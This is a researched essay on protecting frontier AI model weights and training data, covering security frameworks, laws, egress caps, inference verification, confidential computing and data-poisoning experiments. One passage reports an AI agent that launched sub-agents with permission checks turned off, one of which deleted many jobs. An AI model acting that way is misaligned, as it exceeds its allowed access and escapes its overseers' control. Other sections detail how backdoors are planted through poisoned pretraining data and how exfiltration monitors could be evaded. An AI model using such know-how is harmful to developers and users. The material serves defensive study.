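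OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 based security requirements on the company's own ratings of a model's capability. Models rated "High" needed security controls before deployment. Models rated "Critical" also needed them during development, but OpenAI had not yet specified the controls for that level. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 limited access to the company's most dangerous models to a small number of experts, with protection against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practical. Limiting access helps guard against insiders, but the framework based the level of protection on what was practical for Meta rather than on which attackers it needed to stop.

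### What outsiders have checked

Almost all of this comes from the companies' own accounts. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, so she is well placed to judge, but she stressed that the estimate was her own. She also said that researchers still sometimes kept weights on their laptops. A company that allows this does not meet SL2, which requires weights to stay on servers.

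Anthropic has invited more outside review than its policy requires, but little of the published review concerns weights. The evaluation organisation METR had access to non-public evidence for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a different part of the February risk report. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but did not. Anthropic also plans a roughly annual outside check on whether it followed its policy's procedures, but the check won't assess whether the defences work.

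Readers cannot fill the gap from the public report. As rud.is points out, Anthropic redacted the caveats on six of the ten weight controls without indicating which six. Anthropic has good reason to hide weaknesses from attackers, but a reader who knows that a second person must approve access, and does not know the exceptions, cannot tell how much protection the rule gives.

Some of the best public evidence comes from failures disclosed by Anthropic. One employee, whose AI use the company was not logging, gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents only because of the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that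 would very likely block this way of bypassing permission checks, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee on sensitive clusters. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking the company's monitoring of its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

Neither episode involved stolen weights. But RAND's SL3 relies on monitoring sensitive activity, and here a program acting as an insider worked in a sensitive place that nobody was monitoring.

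### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law sets no security level, but a company that breaks its own published framework faces a fine. This gives the voluntary policies some legal force, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less in them.

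California's law requires developers to report unauthorised access to model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer whose best model was stolen might have nothing to report. Anthropic (2026) has proposed that theft or malicious alteration of a covered model's weights should count even without such harm. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a safety framework and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California.

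European law is more demanding, as the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed and Meta did not, explains how to meet this requirement. Signatories must state which attackers their security should stop, and these must include insiders. They must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt. The code's security measures stop applying to a model once someone publishes the weights of a more capable one.

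### Whether anyone can reach SL5

In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible". It avoided measures that depend on new scientific research, but some of the equipment SL5 requires did not exist, such as a sealed device that could run a large model without releasing its weights. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed more about SL5 than about any other part of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's cautious definition of SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system would stop most such operations.

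Thiergart was more hopeful. Her task force wants to give US developers the option of SL5 within about three years, which would require radically simpler systems and a lot of government help. She did not think developers could simply copy how governments protect secrets, because security clearances take too long and many key engineers are not US citizens. Strict compartmentalisation would also slow research too much, and few researchers would move to a remote site next to a data centre. She left open whether a developer at SL5 could serve customers at all.

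Beyond its staffing demands, SL5 requires developers to put security ahead of keeping the service running, so engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault.

Anthropic's experience is the most concrete public evidence on whether extreme security is feasible. Early in 2026 it planned a small mock-up of its research systems under such security, including isolated networks. *Previous goals* (2026) records that Anthropic postponed the first phase in May, and that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to test how much they reduced productivity. Anthropic (2026) now plans to run some finished models in isolated environments soon.

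This counts against the view that isolation is out of reach, but it falls far short of SL5. Anthropic prioritized other work over the matching physical security, without which an isolated network is exposed to anyone who can get into the building. Its October update also gives no figure for lost productivity, which is the most important number for the argument.

Separating preparation for SL5 from working under it can narrow the dispute. RAND advises a developer that may need high security soon to begin the slowest projects before it has finished the lower levels. The developer would pay for design and construction now, and accept the heavier restrictions only if its models became dangerous enough. However, a commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI safety requires, argues that SL4 would be inadequate in the meantime for AI that substantially speeds up research, because states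 would make stealing it a top priority.

### Copying a model without stealing it

A more basic objection to SL5 is that weights may be the wrong thing to guard so closely. Someone can acquire much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on the first model's answers. RAND included distillation among the 38 vectors. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists it among seven kinds of misuse that the company had disrupted since December 2025. The only misuse case in the report that involved Anthropic's most capable class of models was distillation.

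Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the copier obtains roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to measurably improve its own model at coding, hacking or biology tasks. To make transcripts less useful to copiers, the company shows users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original. For Fable 5, a model it released in 2026, it also has a smaller model shorten and rephrase much of the text Fable writes between uses of software tools.

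Anthropic tested these measures by training other models on real transcripts. The benefit to a copier clearly fell for coding and hacking, rud.is reports. The results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, strengthen the objection because the best of them are only months behind the best closed models. If a rival can copy a model by training on its answers, or wait for a free equivalent, a thief gains only a short lead. Defences are then hard to justify if they could slow the developer's research as much as a theft would help its competitors. The website rud.is suggests that open models such as GLM 5.3 already match Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, but it gives no test results to support this.

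The objection is strongest for models that have been on sale for a while, and the EU accepts it in its exemption for models that an open model has overtaken. It is much weaker for unreleased models, because outsiders cannot collect their answers. Stolen weights also come without the safeguards around them. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Anthropic surrounds Fable with more filters that block dangerous requests. Someone who stole Fable's weights would therefore have Mythos without any filters. Anthropic could also cut off the contractors who accessed Mythos Preview without authorisation in spring 2026, but not someone with a copy of the weights.

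Even a lead of a few months can matter. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from general release while partners used it to help secure critical software, and anyone who stole it during that period could have attacked systems the partners had not yet fixed. A lead would matter more if AI began to speed up AI research, since whoever had the better model could use it to build the next one sooner.

Better defences against distillation may also make stealing weights more attractive. Anthropic expects the incentive to steal them to rise as it checks customers more carefully and makes outputs harder to copy. A developer that protected only its outputs would push determined attackers towards the weights.

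Thiergart gives a different reply, which would hold even if China had caught up completely. Two rivals with equally good models have little to steal from each other, but each has more reason to sabotage the other, especially if AI is accelerating research and a few lost weeks could decide who leads. A subtly sabotaged training run might use up months of computing time before anyone noticed. On this view, the main reason to reach the higher security levels is to prevent tampering. However, RAND designed its scale around theft, and some of its measures, such as egress limits, do much less against tampering.

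## Slowing the removal of weights from a data centre

Egress limits do little against tampering, but they can slow a theft because the weights are so large. If physical security holds, the weights have to leave over the network, as Karvonen pointed out in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024). The time this takes is the file size divided by the rate at which data may leave. A developer that sells text sends little data with each answer, so it can cap that rate far below its network's capacity.

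### What a cap buys

A 1-terabyte model would cross a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in 80 seconds. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers a model of that size in a data centre that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day. If the developer caps outgoing data at that amount, removing the weights would take at least one day.

The cap raises the minimum time for the theft from 80 seconds to a day, which is about a thousand times longer but still short. To finish in a day, the thief would have to replace every answer with stolen data, and customers would complain almost at once. A thief who used 1 percent of the traffic to stay hidden would need 100 days. The cap matters most against someone who doesn't mind being noticed, because without it the file is gone before anyone can react. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a leak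 lasting months or years may deliver a model that is no longer worth having, which is plausible when the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

Ryan Greenblatt made the case for capping uploads in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post for the AI safety research group Redwood Research. He argued that, over its whole life, a developer's best model would probably send out at most a few orders of magnitude more data than its weights contain. If customers used it much more than that, the developer would do better to spend the money on training a stronger model. Prompts don't add to the total because they are incoming data, and rejected drafts and intermediate reasoning can stay in the data centre. Greenblatt, who said he was no security expert, gave a 25 percent chance that a cap could cheaply stop every theft short of a physical one, and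 a 60 percent chance that it would at least be a useful line of defence.

In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), Roy Rinberg guesses that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day, roughly the size of a frontier model. A commenter estimates 1 to 10 terabytes for the weights and the same range for each data centre's daily output. At those rates, a popular model produces as much text as the size of its weights hundreds of times a year, so a developer cannot simply cap a data centre's total output below the size of the weights.

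Rinberg proposes compressing the answers, which would let the developer set a lower cap. Copies of a weaker model, whose loss the developer can tolerate, run on both sides of the cap and predict the text, so only the parts they get wrong take up much room. On ordinary chat, this increases the time needed to remove the weights from one day to about 5 days, or 10 with versions of the weaker model specialised by subject. Asking the strong model to shorten its answers increases it to about 20 days on mathematics and coding problems.

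The accompanying paper, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), describes the most extreme version. A small model outside the data centre drafts an answer, and the large model inside sends back only ten yes-or-no replies to questions about the draft. This would give defenders 250 days if it worked every time. But on harder problems it closed only 7 to 38 percent of the gap between the two models, and Rinberg does not consider it ready for use.

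At least one developer already has some form of cap. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary egress bandwidth controls, which it singled out from more than 100 security measures as more specific to protecting weights.

### A smaller file needs a tighter cap

A thief can also shorten the transfer by compressing the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a thief who has already broken into the server and can read the weights, but who is not in the building and so cannot plug in a drive. It also assumes that the developer inspects outgoing traffic, so the thief has to hide the data in ordinary-looking answers sent to accounts the thief controls.

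Companies compress models too, usually two- to fourfold, but theirs have to run efficiently straight away. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training, which costs far less than training a model from nothing. Brown and colleagues report a 16-fold reduction with little loss. Their test model, Qwen2-1.5B, scored 54.9 percent on a standard multiple-choice exam after compression and repair, compared with 56.5 before. (They cut each number from 16 bits to 1.15, which is closer to 14-fold.)

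That model has about a thousandth as many parameters as the frontier model in the paper's calculations, and the evidence on larger models is mixed. Qwen2-7B's score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at roughly tenfold compression, although it received only a twentieth of the repair training. The paper also suggests that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, but this is based only on how closely the compressed weights match the originals. Nobody tested whether the restored model still worked. A cautious defender could reasonably plan for sixteenfold compression, but claims of 100-fold or more are still conjecture.

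If removing the full weights file takes 160 days under a cap on outbound data, removing a file one-sixteenth the size takes 10. To restore the 160 days, the developer would have to cut the cap 16-fold, which it can't do if the cap is already close to the level of customer traffic.

The amount of slack depends heavily on the product. Brown and colleagues estimate how long it would take to steal a 3.6-terabyte model through 200,000 accounts if one bit in ten of each answer carried stolen data. Their formula and inputs give the times below. The last column assumes 32-fold compression, which is an extreme case.

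| What each user receives per day | Full file | File compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The researchers assume a 0.1 percent chance of detection per day. At that rate, a thief stealing from the text-only service has about one chance in 400 of taking the full file unnoticed, but an 83 percent chance with the compressed file. The detection rate is a guess, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that it does not change with the thief's level of activity. Moving from text to video makes a much bigger difference than compression. One response is to let the servers that hold the language model's weights send out only text, and have separate machines turn that text into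 speech or pictures.

Brown and colleagues also tested three defences that change the weights. One was training a model to resist compression, but this made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress, which is negligible compared with a 16-fold reduction in size. Another was rearranging the weights at intervals without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. A thief could undo this with little effort for a single layer, though recovering a whole model looked much harder.

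The researchers prefer a forensic watermark, a hidden 128-bit mark in the weights that records when and where a copy was running. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and it survived a round of further training. They did not test it against someone trying to remove it. The watermark does not slow a theft, and the developer can read it only after obtaining the stolen copy, which would probably never happen if a state ran the model in secret.

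### Checking answers against the model

Both estimates depend on how much stolen data a thief can hide in each answer. Inference verification reduces that amount by checking whether the model would have produced the answer the server sent.

A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each at random according to the probabilities it gives every possible next token. The random numbers are generated from a starting value called a seed, so a second server with the same model, prompt and seed should draw the same tokens. A thief who hides data in an answer has to change some of the draws. In the design by Rinberg and colleagues, the developer logs every prompt, answer and seed, and an isolated server recomputes a random sample of the answers.

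Honest servers' outputs do not match perfectly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group their calculations. The verifier therefore estimates how likely rounding alone is to explain each token. It labels a token dangerous if rounding is an unlikely explanation and the model ranked the token low among its choices.

Rinberg and colleagues calculated the worst case by counting how many tokens the verifier would accept at each position and assuming that the thief exploited every choice. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model tested, this left less than 0.5 percent of the original capacity for hidden data. A theft that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200 days. The paper gives the false-positive rate as 1 percent in its abstract but 0.01 percent in the main text. *how would you steal model weights out of a datacenter without getting caught?*,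 a post on the same results, also gives 0.01 percent.

A commenter on that post calculated that buying enough output to carry a 1-terabyte model would cost $1.4 million. The commenter appears to have mistaken bytes for bits, so the true figure is nearer $11 million. With verification, the cost would exceed $2 billion, more than the reported cost of training the models of a few years ago.

Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it, because the verifier can process the finished answer in a single pass, typically 3 to 10 times faster than it was written, and needs to check only a sample of answers. Cryptographic proofs would give stronger guarantees but take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models of moderate size. The same check also catches ordinary faults in the developer's servers, which offsets some of the expense.

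The 200-day figure is for the uncompressed file, however. A thief who compressed it 16-fold and could use all of the traffic would need only about 12 days. The design also requires a verification server that the thief has not reached, logs that nobody can alter, and a secret choice of which answers to check. Someone who has taken over the main servers may well have the access to attack these too.

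Defenders must also decide when a pattern among thousands of weak signals justifies an alarm. Rinberg and colleagues scored single tokens and left that decision to each developer. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found that between 41 and 87 percent of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, depending on the model. An alarm that reacts to individual tokens will eventually go off on honest traffic, and a patient thief can keep mismatches within the normal range.

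The monitor accumulates evidence across answers in a score that starts at 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by 1 + λ(A − q), where A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch of a given severity and 0 if not, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ is a weight chosen using only earlier answers. On honest traffic the expected multiplier is at most 1, so the score does not tend to rise. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. The monitor averages seven such scores, one for each level of severity, and sounds the alarm when the average reaches 200. Even with an allowance for a badly estimated q, the chance of any false alarm stays below 1 percent however long the monitor runs.

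The researchers simulated 1,000 streams of 250 answers for each of four models. When the thief did not know the seed, the monitor caught every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and never raised a false alarm. An alarm based on the 2025 token labels caught none of these thieves and went off on every honest stream. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the labels, because the newer paper had to choose an alarm rule for them, but it shows that the labels are not enough on their own.

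A thief who knows the seed can confine the changes to places where rounding errors are common, which makes detection much less reliable. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor detected every stream at the two faster leak rates but only 5.6 percent at the slowest. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model used for the 200-day figure, it detected none at any rate tested. The fastest of those leaks carried about 0.03 bits per token, which is slow for stealing a whole model but would reveal a 256-bit encryption key in under 9,000 tokens.

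The guarantee against false alarms also holds only while the model, the serving software and the mix of prompts stay as they were during calibration. In a commercial service, all of these change often, so someone would have to keep recalibrating the monitor on traffic known to be legitimate.

### Keeping the weights unreadable

Caps and verification assume that a thief can already read the weights. Confidential computing tries to prevent that by running the model in a sealed-off part of the hardware that other software on the machine cannot inspect. The hardware also issues a signed statement of which code is running, so a developer can check a rented machine before sending it the weights. According to Gekker and colleagues, Microsoft is working with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic to bring confidential computing to commercial services. Most of the effort concerns finished models, although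 training clusters hold equally sensitive checkpoints.

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites an increase in response time of roughly 10 to 20 percent from this protection, and says that most models run without it. It also notes that Nvidia's version encrypts data moving between the main processor and the graphics chip but leaves the weights unencrypted in the chip's own memory. The hardware controls which programs may read them, but this does not stop someone who probes the memory directly.

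Encrypted memory does not fully protect against physical access either. Since 2025, academic teams have published several attacks on Intel's and AMD's enclaves, including Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. These attacks use hardware fitted between a server's processor and its memory.

CloakLM is software intended to make a raw copy of a graphics chip's memory hard to use. Serving software normally stores weights in long unbroken runs and in the model's order, so someone with a copy of the memory can tell which numbers belong together. CloakLM loads the layers in random order, scatters them across the memory and can reshuffle them later. It also fills spare capacity on the link to the main processor with dummy traffic, which increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes.

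The researchers rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model from an unprotected server's memory in about eight hours. With CloakLM running, they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. The dummy traffic added 9 to 36 seconds to loading a model, and each reshuffle took 1.5 to 3 seconds. Reshuffling did not measurably slow answers as long as it happened no more than about once every 1,000 steps.

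These tests used models of at most 30 billion parameters and replayed attacks that predate CloakLM. To test eavesdropping on the link, the researchers simulated the spying hardware in software and used a small image classifier instead of a language model. A thief who studied CloakLM might find a better way to sort the pieces, as Brown and colleagues did for a single layer of rearranged weights. Jain and colleagues claim only to make theft harder. They also assume that the server is trustworthy, so CloakLM does not protect against the intruder considered in the work on caps and verification, who already controls the server.

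Gekker and colleagues propose a more thorough solution, the secure weight module. This tamper-resistant device would store the weights and do all the computation on them, with no operating system and only a minimal interface for questions and answers. It resembles the sealed device that RAND found was not yet available in 2024. Banks and certificate authorities already keep cryptographic keys in similar modules, but those contain fairly simple chips, whereas a secure weight module would have to enclose the equivalent of a full graphics processor.

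Leading firms estimate that the tamper resistance alone would take 18 months to 4 years, and the complete module is probably several years from production. Gekker and colleagues suggest a target of less than 10 percent performance loss. They leave open who would hold the keys and how to update the device without making it vulnerable. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that the model's answers don't gradually reveal the model, and a customer could still train a copy on them.

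### Who can get around the cap

An intruder who cannot remove the weights but controls the servers could still run the model there without any monitoring. Redwood Research's post mentions this as a remaining concern. Greenblatt thought it considerably less bad than having the weights stolen, and the developer can stop it by regaining control of its machines.

A person inside the building is harder to stop, because a drive that holds several terabytes fits in a pocket and neither the network cap nor the verifier would detect the copy. Brown et al. and Rinberg et al. both exclude this case from their calculations. Greenblatt proposed a data centre with a single entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and maintenance crews of five who watch one another. A company that rents its machines from a cloud provider would find this hard to arrange. Confidential computing removes some of the provider's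 access, but a technician with time alone at a server could attempt the published physical attacks.

An administrator who can raise the cap could reduce the time needed to remove the weights from 200 days to minutes, and one who can copy the weights to a machine outside the capped network could avoid the cap altogether. Greenblatt suggested using cables that physically cannot carry data above a certain rate, so that raising the limit would require visible work on the building. If the two-party authorisation that Anthropic uses to protect its weights also covered the cap, one employee could not lift it alone.

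Requiring approval to raise the cap on outgoing data would help less when the request looks reasonable. A developer that adds voice or video legitimately needs to send out far more data, and the engineer who asks for the higher cap may be the insider. The approver would have to know how much traffic the new product should create, and somebody would have to lower the cap again if that traffic never came.

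## Poisoned training data: the 250-document experiment

Limits on outgoing data don't prevent data poisoning, which means placing material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. Developers collect so much from the public web that outsiders can attempt this as well as insiders. Researchers long assumed that the attacker could edit the training set, and studied what damage would follow. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* whether an outsider could alter the training set at all.

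### Datasets made of web addresses

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Curators do this because copyright, privacy and storage costs discourage them from distributing copies. LAION-5B, for example, has five billion entries. Years can pass between the curator's visit to a page and the user's, and in that time the owner may replace the picture or let the address lapse, allowing someone else to take it over. Users then train on something the curator never saw, and they cannot tell from the list that it has changed.

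Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of the images in either of two popular datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. In a test on their own computers, altering just 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent of LAION-400M, made a model misidentify a chosen picture in 60 percent of attempts. They also monitored a sample of web addresses and counted more than 800 downloads of such datasets that somebody could have poisoned, but found no sign that anyone had. The one suspicious address in their most detailed check belonged to a speculator who used it to show advertisements.

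The researchers recommended publishing a hash of each image so that users can discard any picture that has changed. Six datasets now include such hashes, and the researchers added an option to check them to the most popular download tool. The check stops the substitution completely for anyone who uses it, but it also discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many of the rest had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

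Wikipedia has a related problem because developers train on periodic snapshots of it. Volunteers reverse about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90 percent within a day, but a bad edit stays in any snapshot taken before they reverse it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that up to 6.5 percent of English articles were vulnerable to this, without accounting for the bans and rate limits that would stop many attempts. They suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release.

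Neither fix suits Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which developers take much of their training text. It has no approved original to compare a page with and no editors who review changes.

### Seventy-two models

Access to a dataset is only useful to an attacker if a small amount of poisoned text is enough. In earlier experiments, researchers usually expressed this amount as a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. For a large model, that is far more text than most outsiders could add. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the amount needed grows with the size of the training data.

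Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained three models for each combination of model size, dataset size and number of poisoned documents, 72 in total.

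The documents were meant to plant a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. The researchers chose this behaviour because success was easy to define and they could measure it during pretraining. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, can be measured only after fine-tuning.

To measure the attack's success, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the phrase, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of each token given the text before it. A perplexity of 50 means the text is about as unpredictable as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted an increase of more than 50 as a success because the text was visibly degraded by then.

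With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work reliably in any model. With 250, it worked at every size, and by the end of training the phrase raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 in the larger ones. With 500 documents, the final increase was between about 355 and 460 at all four sizes. The models wrote normally when the phrase was absent.

The training records suggest that larger models did not need more poisoned documents. Perplexity began to rise after the smallest model had trained on about 150 to 250 poisoned documents, and after about 100 to 125 for the two largest. Doubling or halving the clean data had little effect on when the rise began. The pass-or-fail results alone cannot establish this, because the study tried only three quantities of poisoned documents. A threshold that rose from, say, 120 to 240 documents as models grew would have produced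 the same results.

Two further experiments support the main result. Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even though their share of the data varied from 0.1 to 5 percent. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse those that did not. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave similar results.

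### A shrinking share

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. At the study's standard ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, their share of the training data is 420,000 ÷ (20 × parameters). If the number of poisoned documents stays at 250, doubling the number of parameters halves that share.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1 percent |
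|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

Under the older assumption, larger models were harder to poison, because an attacker needed more than 20 times as many documents for the largest model as for the smallest. If the number is fixed, a larger training set helps the attacker. A developer that collects more of the web gives outsiders more places to leave 250 documents and makes each document harder to find. FineWeb, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl, has more than 15 trillion English tokens, so 250 documents totaling 420,000 tokens would make up about one token in 36 million.

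Nobody has shown that 250 documents would work on a frontier model. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, and the frontier model that Brown and colleagues assumed in their theft calculations is well over a hundred times larger. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend continues as models grow, and notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass safety guardrails than ones that produce gibberish.

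The effect of some kinds of poison depends on their share of the training data. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues gave models a hidden bias in favor of a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, using fine-tuning data that never visibly mentioned it. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, the same 40% share. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also treats general damage, meaning how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text, as a function of the poisoned share.

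A plausible explanation is that a backdoor's trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so training on more clean text does little to remove the backdoor, whereas every good document helps improve general competence. If so, the 250-document result is a much stronger reason to worry about hidden behaviour than about junk lowering a model's quality.

### From gibberish to harmful commands

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* with a much more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an AI agent run an attacker's program on its user's machine. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 percent was poison. They then turned the models into agents that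 type commands on a computer, through fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning (training by rewards for completed tasks), all on clean data.

The backdoor survived all three stages. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of test prompts, compared with 10.5 percent for the other kind. Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06 percent of samples. They also scored about the same as clean models on ordinary tests, so a developer that looked only at benchmark results would have had no reason to suspect them.

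Those figures come from about 100 million tokens of poison. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the less effective trigger worked on only 1.4 percent of prompts, again counting any success in 32 attempts. A similar amount, 420,000 tokens, had reliably produced gibberish, so the harmful behaviour was much harder to plant, at least with this trigger. The exact percentage means little, because it comes from a single training run and a run with 20 times as much poison did slightly worse. An agent that serves millions of people could still do serious damage even if the attack rarely worked.

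Larger models were more vulnerable in every setting. With the stronger trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1 percent in the smallest model to 51.9 percent in the middle one and 92.7 percent in the largest. But all three models were trained on the same amount of data with the same amount of poison, so the experiment does not test whether a fixed number of documents is enough as datasets grow.

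Other results on later training are more encouraging. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning substantially weakened backdoors that coding agents had inherited from an earlier stage, but that subsequent reinforcement learning could preserve what was left and in some settings strengthened it. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor.

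In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend with size. They trained models to favour one company over a competitor, with no trigger. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 percent. The trigger is again probably the reason for the difference. Clean fine-tuning may affect a bias that can appear in any answer, but it contains no examples of how to respond to a secret phrase. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and all these models are small by current standards.

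### How much planted text gets through

In its account of the 250-document study, Anthropic argued that publication would help defenders more than attackers, because an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into a curated dataset, and knowing the required number of documents does not solve that. Graf and colleagues have since estimated how difficult this is for text that visitors add to web pages they do not own. They simulated the whole process on archived pages to avoid disturbing live sites.

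They found that 3.4 percent of sampled pages had a place for such text. In 71.9 percent of those cases, the added text was still there after software had extracted the main text from the page. Only 5.5 percent of the pages that got this far passed the filters of Dolma 3, a public training dataset. Multiplying the three gives the chance that text aimed at a random page ends up in the training data:

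0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent.

At that rate, an attacker would have to target roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the dataset, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible. They note that 0.13 percent of Common Crawl is still more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3.

The calculation favors the attacker because the added texts averaged fewer than 40 words, whereas each of the 250 documents in the earlier study ran to 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 such short texts would poison a model. The calculation also leaves out moderators and spam filters, which would delete many of the additions before a crawler arrived. However, an attacker who studied which pages usually reach training sets could do better than one who chose pages at random.

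### People who have tried

Several groups have openly tried to influence training data, or appear to have. The evidence that they intended to is much stronger than the evidence that they succeeded.

The largest suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 pro-Russian websites that a French government agency exposed in February 2024. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual language model, the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. Because few people read the sites, investigators inferred from the network's behavior that its main aim was apparently to flood the training data of language models. An audit later found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of responses. This doesn't show that the articles affected training, since a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a false article it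 has just found.

A smaller case from August 2026 shows a similar gap. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group devoted to poisoning had gained 46,000 followers since January, and that such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The summary draws on live search results, so the false claim could have appeared there without entering any model's weights. The search company can also remove such a claim quickly, whereas a developer might have to retrain a poisoned model.

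Propaganda in a dataset also does not prove that anyone planted it there. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collects 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual sister dataset. Governments ran these outlets to influence human readers long before language models existed, and crawlers picked up their articles along with other web pages.

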